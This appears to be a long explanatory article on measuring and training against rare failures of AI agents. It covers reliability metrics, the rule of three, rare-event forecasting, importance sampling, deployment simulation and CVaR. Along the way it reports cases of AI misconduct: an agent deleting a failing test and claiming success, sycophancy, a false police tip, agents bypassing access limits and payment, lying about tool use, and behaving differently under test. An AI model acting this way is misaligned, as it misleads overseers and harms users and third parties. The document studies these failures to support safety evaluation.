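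If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). The actual figure was 47.5%, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. Outside the tasks it always solved, it succeeded on only about 36% of attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the chance of *k* successes in a row only if attempts are independent. The result can also be far too low when tasks differ in difficulty, as it is here.

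*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. Of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model Qwen3.8-27B always solved about 11%, never solved about 11%, and solved the remaining 78% roughly half the time. Someone who tried it once on each task would have little idea which ones it could be trusted to solve.

Published benchmark results often come from a single attempt. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 all five times. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which attempt was recorded. When recorded successes varied on repetition, their scores tended to fall, as one would expect if some of the successes were lucky.

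Coding agents are inconsistent too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed on all three attempts than when they needed only one success.

Some failures happen every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides analytical tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" categories. For 11 of the 13 agents, there was no "divert" task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent did so on only 11% of "divert" tasks. A worst-category score based on this standard would be zero for those 11 agents, however well they did in the other categories. The testers wouldn't have learned much from more attempts at the same tasks.

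Consistency is worth measuring for its own sake, because people in the same situation should get the same treatment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases. At that rate, two customers with identical claims would get different decisions 48% of the time. But a perfectly consistent agent can still be wrong, for example if it wrongly refuses every refund.

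These results give little information about how serious the failures were. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a task counts as a success only if the agent makes every required change to the records and no forbidden ones. This improves on checking the agent's final message, because many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes. But refunding the wrong customer and forgetting to update a ticket each count as one failure.

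In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) graded the severity of misaligned behaviour in 8,600 sessions in which people had used coding agents for their own work. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. If sessions were independent, a programmer would have about an even chance of at least one severe overstatement within 35 sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test that kept failing and then announced that it had converted the tests successfully. The remaining code compiled and passed an automated style check, so a simple pass/fail score might have counted the session as a success.

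### When good scores outvote careful readers

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a developer can also let favourable averages outweigh the concerns of people who have noticed a problem. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

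Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests and an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and measures their reactions with aggregates such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Both kinds of test gave good results. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The expert testers who sensed a problem were worried mainly about tone and style.

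OpenAI later described its decision to release the update anyway as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure mattered.

The flattery wasn't rare, so a larger sample or more attempts per prompt wouldn't have solved the problem. Users had seen the behaviour and many of them liked it, and OpenAI counted their thumbs-up ratings as evidence of quality. A worst-category score would have caught the problem only if someone had created a category for sycophancy. The testers' impressions were the best warning OpenAI had, but it gave more weight to metrics that didn't measure sycophancy.

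The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is easy to accept in hindsight, but the testers' complaint was vague at the time, and a company that held back every update that "felt" slightly off would probably hold back some good ones. It would have been better to find out what the testers had noticed, for example by collecting the conversations that bothered them and having other people read those.

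OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and might let volunteers try some updates before launch. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. That last change matters most here because it lets concerns from a few careful readers outweigh a favourable average.

### A false tip to the police

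On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer.

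Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The company didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

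Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with several other actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and reached data that the owners had restricted. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins into real computer systems that it had reported earlier.

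Anthropic describes most of these actions as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. A score based only on finishing tasks would pass an agent that takes the data without paying and fail one that stops at the payment page. If the first agent did this on every attempt, it would get a perfect passᵏ score. A test can detect the problem only if it also checks what the agent did along the way, as Li and colleagues do with forbidden changes to records.

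The tip also shows why severity is hard to score. It did little harm only because the site marked it as spam. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Potential harm is the better measure for comparing models, since the spam filter wasn't part of the model, but testers have to estimate it and may disagree. Intent also complicates the judgement. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but the police would have received the same false statement either way.

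The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards achieved perfect scores on the company's test of "agentic misalignment", which includes whether a model resorts to blackmail. The false tip doesn't contradict that score, since filling in a form carelessly is very different from blackmail. But it does show that a perfect score on one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about other kinds.

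Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of test scenarios that included attempted murder, according to a passage Willison quotes from the model's test report. The scenarios were all variants of three, and the model had often said that it recognised a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or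 wrong. An agent can misunderstand a test's purpose in the same way each time, so repeating the test doesn't remove the error.

In its October report, Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in trials. These measures limit the damage a model can do during testing, but they don't change how it would score.

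### Problems with worst-case scores

A score that depends on the worst results is noisier than an average. To estimate passᵏ from *n* attempts with *c* successes, researchers calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts contains no failure, so the paper estimates a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. Ten attempts are too few for such a precise estimate. One more success would raise it to 20%, and one fewer would lower it to zero. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the correct figure would be 17%. The formula is right on average, so its errors largely cancel over hundreds of tasks, but its estimate for any single task is unreliable.

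Worst-category scores have a different problem. They are usually too low, because each is the lowest of several noisy averages. Suppose a model is equally good at everything and succeeds 90% of the time. With ten categories of 100 questions each, its worst category will score about 85% on average. With only ten questions per category, it will score about 74%. A developer could spend months fixing a weakness that doesn't exist. Retesting the apparent worst category with new questions is an easy way to check.

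Weighting answers by severity makes the average score noisy, because a few answers can dominate it. Nearly all of model D's average score of 2.1 comes from its two lethal answers. If D's true rate is two lethal answers per 1,000, about one in seven new tests of 1,000 questions would contain none, and D would then look as safe as C.

The choice of *k* can also decide which model looks safer. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every question, while another always gives a harmful answer on 20% of questions and never on the others. With one attempt per question, the first model looks safer (10% against 20%). With eight attempts, it gives at least one harmful answer on 57% of questions, while the second model stays at 20%. Both rankings are valid, because the right *k* depends on how people use the model. If most users ask a question once, *k* = 1 is the right choice,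 but a larger *k* makes sense if malicious users can keep trying until they get what they want. With a very large *k*, almost every model that ever gives harmful answers fails on almost every question, so the score can no longer be used to compare them.

The most serious objection to tests that count only harmful answers is that a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request. Anthropic recommends that safety tests also treat unnecessary refusals and excessive hedging as failures, and that they include cases of different severity so developers can report results for each level. One of Anthropic's own test reports has separate sections for requests that violate its rules and for harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would do well on the first and badly on the second.

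A severity-weighted score can account for refusals by penalising them. If a refusal carries the same penalty as a vague answer, a model that refuses all 1,000 health questions has an average penalty of 1.0, between C at 0.1 and D at 2.1. People may disagree with that ranking, since it treats 1,000 refusals as equal to one lethal dose. But the weights make that judgement explicit, and anyone can change them and recalculate.

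Testers can also avoid combining the numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting how often errors occur and how severe they are, keeping the results separate, and setting minimum standards before testing. A model that fails one standard then can't make up for it with friendlier answers, and a developer can't relax a standard after seeing the results. But a test with too few questions can still miss rare failures. If the standard were "no lethal answers to 1,000 questions", model B, which gives one lethal answer per 10,000 questions, would pass about 90% of the time.

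## How can a failure rate be estimated when tests almost never show the failure?

If model B answers 1,000 test questions without a failure, its developer still needs to know how high the failure rate could be. Surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a particular complication face the same question, and they can answer it with a simple formula.

### What a clean test rules out

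A test of *n* independent outputs is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians look for the *p* that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The formula is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a way to put an upper limit on the risk of a complication they haven't yet seen. It works well for samples of more than 30.

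For a batch of 20 harmless outputs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. After 3,000 harmless outputs, the limit is one failure in 1,000, so a model that answers a million questions a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires three million harmless outputs. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

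The limit is easy to misuse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 outputs. There is a 64% chance that at least one version produces 3,000 outputs without a failure. If the developer releases that version because of its clean record, the record is weak evidence of its failure rate, and the developer would need a new test to get a fair limit.

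The rule also assumes that raters notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from their report that they found none. If raters miss 30% of failures, as people did in some of the search experiments, 3,000 outputs with no reported failures support an upper limit of only one in 700 on the failure rate.

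### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all harmless outputs alike, but some are closer to failure than others. A model might comply with one dangerous request once in 100 attempts and with another once in a billion. A test with one answer per request would probably record both as safe.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this hidden difference to forecast failures that a test hasn't shown. They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is producing one specific text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

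The next step is to convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4. The scores have no upper limit, so testers can extend a trend in them indefinitely without forecasting a probability above 100%.

Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship between each score and the share of queries that score at least that high:

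$$\log(\text{share of queries}) = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the ten points lie on a line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds:

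| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

No test query had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, but the forecast is that among a million users, at least one would send a query with about a 1 in 15 chance of producing one.

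Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale. They argue informally for this choice, but the main support is that it fits their data fairly well.

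The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a much larger set would elicit harmful information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

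Across all settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast is one of these. The forecasts tended to overestimate the failure rate, which is the safer error. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

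Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword more than half the time. They also forecast how often instructions such as "act as a health assistant" would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had small errors, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in practice.

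A developer can also use the probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure across all queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

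How well the method would work for model B depends on how its lethal answers are spread across questions. If every medical question has a one-in-10,000 chance of a lethal answer, the elicitation probabilities will show it. If instead one question in 10,000 always gets a lethal answer and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 questions will probably miss the dangerous one. The forecast can still work if similar questions, such as others about the same drug, have a raised probability of a lethal answer. If the dangerous question has nothing in common with the others, a line fitted to them gives no information about it.

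The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model, but didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Their largest forecasts covered fewer than a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line by a factor of a million.

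### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next response, and a grader model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

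The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through other software, and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they settled their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the real rates. Eleven categories covered content such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine mostly covered deceptive behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

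The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) in which a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in only 7 (54%).

The usual tests made six errors, three of them in the extremism category. None of the models gave any unsafe responses to those test prompts, so the tests predicted no change, while the real rate rose and fell several-fold. In the other ten cases, the usual tests were right seven times and the simulation nine. So part of the simulation's advantage is that it could still detect a difference when the usual tests found no failures.

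Contrary to the researchers' main hypothesis, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across categories was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot, and developers don't know beforehand which rates will change.

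The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

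"Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for information. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21. It predicted a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate more than tripled. A developer who relied on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find the cause of such errors. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. The replay did not, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main difference, but the fix needs testing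 on another release.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers therefore had another model invent the results of the agent's actions. They then showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated run only 12% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original code and records of similar actions, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

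Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests. This removes one reason for a model to behave differently before release than after it.

The method still can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Model B's lethal answers are 20 times as common, so the simulation could measure them if the grader recognised a lethal dose. But a behaviour just below the limit would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

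The paper uses a different threshold, about one in 35,000, for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour in the released model's conversations. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, something that common would appear about 20 times on average and almost always at least ten times. The researchers assume that their automated search finds any new misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, but they have limited evidence for this. They found only one new kind across these releases, calculator hacking. The search would have caught it before GPT-5.1 came out, but it was fairly common in that model.

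If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Other researchers have developed several such methods.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The most direct of these methods is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses it to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular request. The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which pushes it towards complying with harmful requests. They sample *k* responses from this version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to write it:

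$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here *h*(*y*) is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose half of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful response.

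They tested the method on five fairly small models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates generally agreed with those from sampling 10,000 responses per request from the original model, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the rarest failures, even 10,000 ordinary samples are a poor benchmark, so the method's accuracy is harder to judge.

If the unsafe version is too similar to the original model, it seldom produces a harmful response. If it is too different, it produces harmful responses that the original would almost never write, and a few unusual samples dominate the estimate. Mixing the two models' word probabilities reduces this problem, as does letting the unsafe version start a response and the original finish it.

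The results also show that the failure rate can depend heavily on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, rephrasing raised the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully from about one in seven million to one in 700. A developer who measured only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the rephrased request by a factor of 10,000.

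The researchers then used the probabilities for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every original request had some in both groups. This is much easier than predicting the risk on a subject the test didn't cover.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers usually don't have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without making an unsafe version. They pause the responses partway through and devote more of the remaining sampling to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. They still use the model's internal activations to identify those responses.

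Any such method needs a way to recognise that a half-finished response is becoming dangerous. The ideal signal would be the exact probability that the response will end in a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the model has written its first word, this probability is the failure rate researchers are trying to estimate. They can't easily train a model to predict it either, because a one-in-a-million failure gives them only about one example per million ordinary runs. They therefore have to use a rough signal and correct for its errors.

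### Approaching the failure in steps

Another approach is to break one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one response in ten is longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those is longer than 3,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 10,000. The chance of a response longer than 10,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. In general, if *s* is a score that rises as a response gets closer to the failure, and the thresholds *L*₁ to *L*ₘ rise until *L*ₘ marks the failure itself, then

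$$P(s \ge L_m) = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times P(s \ge L_m \mid s \ge L_{m-1})$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample if researchers can generate new examples that have already passed the previous threshold. Engineers have long used this technique, called multilevel splitting or subset simulation, to estimate how likely structures are to fail.

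RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies this to prompts. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens (words or parts of words) from the vocabulary of a small second model. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the model being tested and keeps the tenth that produce the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts' numbers, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the shortest one kept. It repeats the selection and the changes until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target length.

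For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was 20,000 tokens. The first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate required 3,700 responses. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained only about one response that reached the target.

The researchers tested ten open models for overlong and repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong responses only. The average of five RARETRAP runs agreed with ordinary sampling in all four cases where they compared the two. They make no claims about RARETRAP's accuracy for much rarer failures, which they couldn't check this way.

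A bigger problem is that the results depend on which prompts the formula generates. When the researchers replaced the second model, which also changed the vocabulary, estimates changed by up to a factor of about 100. One Nemotron model gave overlong responses to 55% of prompts from one vocabulary and 0.9% from another. The generated prompts also aren't a sample of what people ask. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. The researchers say their figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

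Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of much rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Without using a prompt, they change the numbers in the model's last layer, from which it calculates the next word. Their score is the margin by which the model favours a chosen word over every other word. They raise this score in steps until the model picks that word, while keeping the numbers similar to those that real inputs produce.

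The tests used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was just the model ranking a particular token highest. Using small models made it possible to check the estimates, because earlier researchers had already run each model on about four billion random inputs. Even that many is barely enough. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times, so the rate treated as the true one has a standard error of about 48%.

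Importance sampling over input texts often found no examples of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. A faster method that recombines parts of the last layer's numbers tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. The method can also reach combinations of numbers that no actual text would produce.

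### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

To choose the best of these methods, researchers need to measure each estimate's error, but the usual measures don't work well for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, which looks nearly perfect. Measures that compare logarithms have the opposite problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the average error infinite.

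Parulekar and Liu propose a score that avoids both problems. If *q* is the true probability and *p* the estimate, the penalty is

$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The researchers multiply each penalty by *q*^(α−2), so that an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten receives about the same penalty whether the event is rare or extremely rare. They show that, for any given event, the penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so a method can't improve its score by biasing its estimates.

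α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When α is 1.5, the two errors are equally bad. When α is 2 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low is 4.8 times as bad as one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 100, the ratio is 26.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of methods. With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method had the best score on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, the method that tends to overestimate did better. For lethal medical answers, a developer would probably want the higher setting, since an underestimate could lead to a release that kills people, while an overestimate would lead to more testing. But researchers can only use the score to compare methods on events whose true probability they already know, so a developer can't use it to measure how wrong the estimate for a new model is.

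### Severity and failures nobody has defined

All of these methods estimate *p* in the inequality *pL* < *d*, which is how often something happens, but none of them estimates *L*, the harm it does. OpenAI's graders decide whether a response belongs to a category such as violent wrongdoing, and a category can contain both mild and catastrophic cases. RARETRAP measures severity only as the length or repetitiveness of a response. The setting α reflects how serious a bad estimate would be, which isn't the same as how much harm the failure does.

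A developer can set an upper limit on the rate of catastrophic responses by reading only the responses a grader flags. GPT-5.4 had about 16 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000 responses, so a simulation of a million responses would produce about 160. One person could read all of these in a day or two. If none were catastrophic, the rule of three would put the limit for this kind of response at three in a million, the same as if someone had read the whole million. This works only if the grader flags every catastrophic response, so the developer would also need to estimate how many it misses.

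Someone also has to define the failure first. Jones and colleagues needed a target sentence or keyword, and importance sampling needs a judge that recognises harmful responses. A developer could adapt RARETRAP to medicine by scoring each answer by how far its dose exceeds the safe maximum, then raising the threshold from two to ten times that maximum. This might estimate overdoses well, but an answer recommending a safe dose of a drug to a child allergic to it would get the lowest possible score.

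OpenAI's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour is the main exception, since it looks for problems that nobody has listed. But it can still find only problems that occur in the conversations OpenAI replays. Williams and colleagues warn that a model with new abilities or tools may fail in situations that never came up with the old one, and that sampling more of the riskiest old conversations wouldn't reveal those failures.

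## What changes when training gives more weight to the worst outcomes?

A developer who has found a rare failure still has to train it out of the model. Ordinary RLHF gives model B's lethal answers almost no weight, because only one output in 10,000 is lethal. Developers can instead train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst outputs. This helps much less when bad outputs are very rare than when they are fairly common.

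### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose a robot has a safety cost budget of 25 per episode. Its cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. The average cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to show how an average hides bad episodes.

Let α be the share of episodes that counts as the tail. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost at the edge of the tail, meaning the lowest cost that at least a share 1 − α of episodes don't exceed. If α is 10%, the robot's VaR is 0, because 90% of its episodes cost nothing. If α is 9%, its VaR jumps to 100. VaR doesn't measure how bad the tail gets. If the ten bad episodes cost a million each, VaR at 10% would still be 0.

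CVaR is the average cost within the tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(u)\,du$$

Here *Q*(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes doesn't exceed. For the robot, CVaR at 10% is the average cost of the ten worst episodes, which is 100. At 20%, the tail also includes ten harmless episodes, so CVaR is 50. At 100%, CVaR equals the mean cost, 10.

Some papers define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR. That definition can give the wrong value when many episodes have the same cost. The robot's VaR at 10% is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the average includes every episode and comes to 10 instead of 100. The integral avoids this problem.

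In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published another way to calculate CVaR, which is convenient for training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The number η is a trial threshold. The formula multiplies the average overshoot above η by 1/α, then adds η. For the robot with α at 10%, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 10 × 10 = 100, and a threshold of 50 gives 50 + 10 × 5 = 100. A threshold of 120 gives 120, and one of −10 gives 190. The lowest possible value is 100, which is the CVaR. Because the CVaR is the formula's lowest value, a training program can adjust η in small steps while it adjusts the policy, without sorting the outcomes to find the tail.

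### Between the mean and the worst case

The mean and CVaR both belong to a family called spectral risk measures, which people use in finance and insurance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use this family to let developers choose how strongly training should respond to bad outcomes. Each measure sorts outcomes from the cheapest to the most costly and takes a weighted average:

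$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 Q_C(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

The weight φ(*u*) can't be negative, can't fall as the cost rises, and must average 1. The robot's risk depends heavily on the choice of weights:

| Measure | Weights | Largest weight | Robot's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 1 | 10 |
| Linear | 2*u* | 2 | 19 |
| Power | 3*u*² | 3 | 27.1 |
| CVaR at 20% | 5 in the tail, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 50 |
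| CVaR at 10% | 10 in the tail, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 100 |
| Strict worst case | all on the single worst outcome | unlimited | 100 |

As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. VaR isn't in the family because it puts all its weight on the edge of the tail and none on the worse outcomes beyond it.

### A rare failure gets at most 1/α times the weight

Suppose an output fails with probability *p* at a cost of *L*, and all other outputs cost nothing. The mean cost is *pL*. If *p* is smaller than α, the failures fill a share *p*/α of the tail, so

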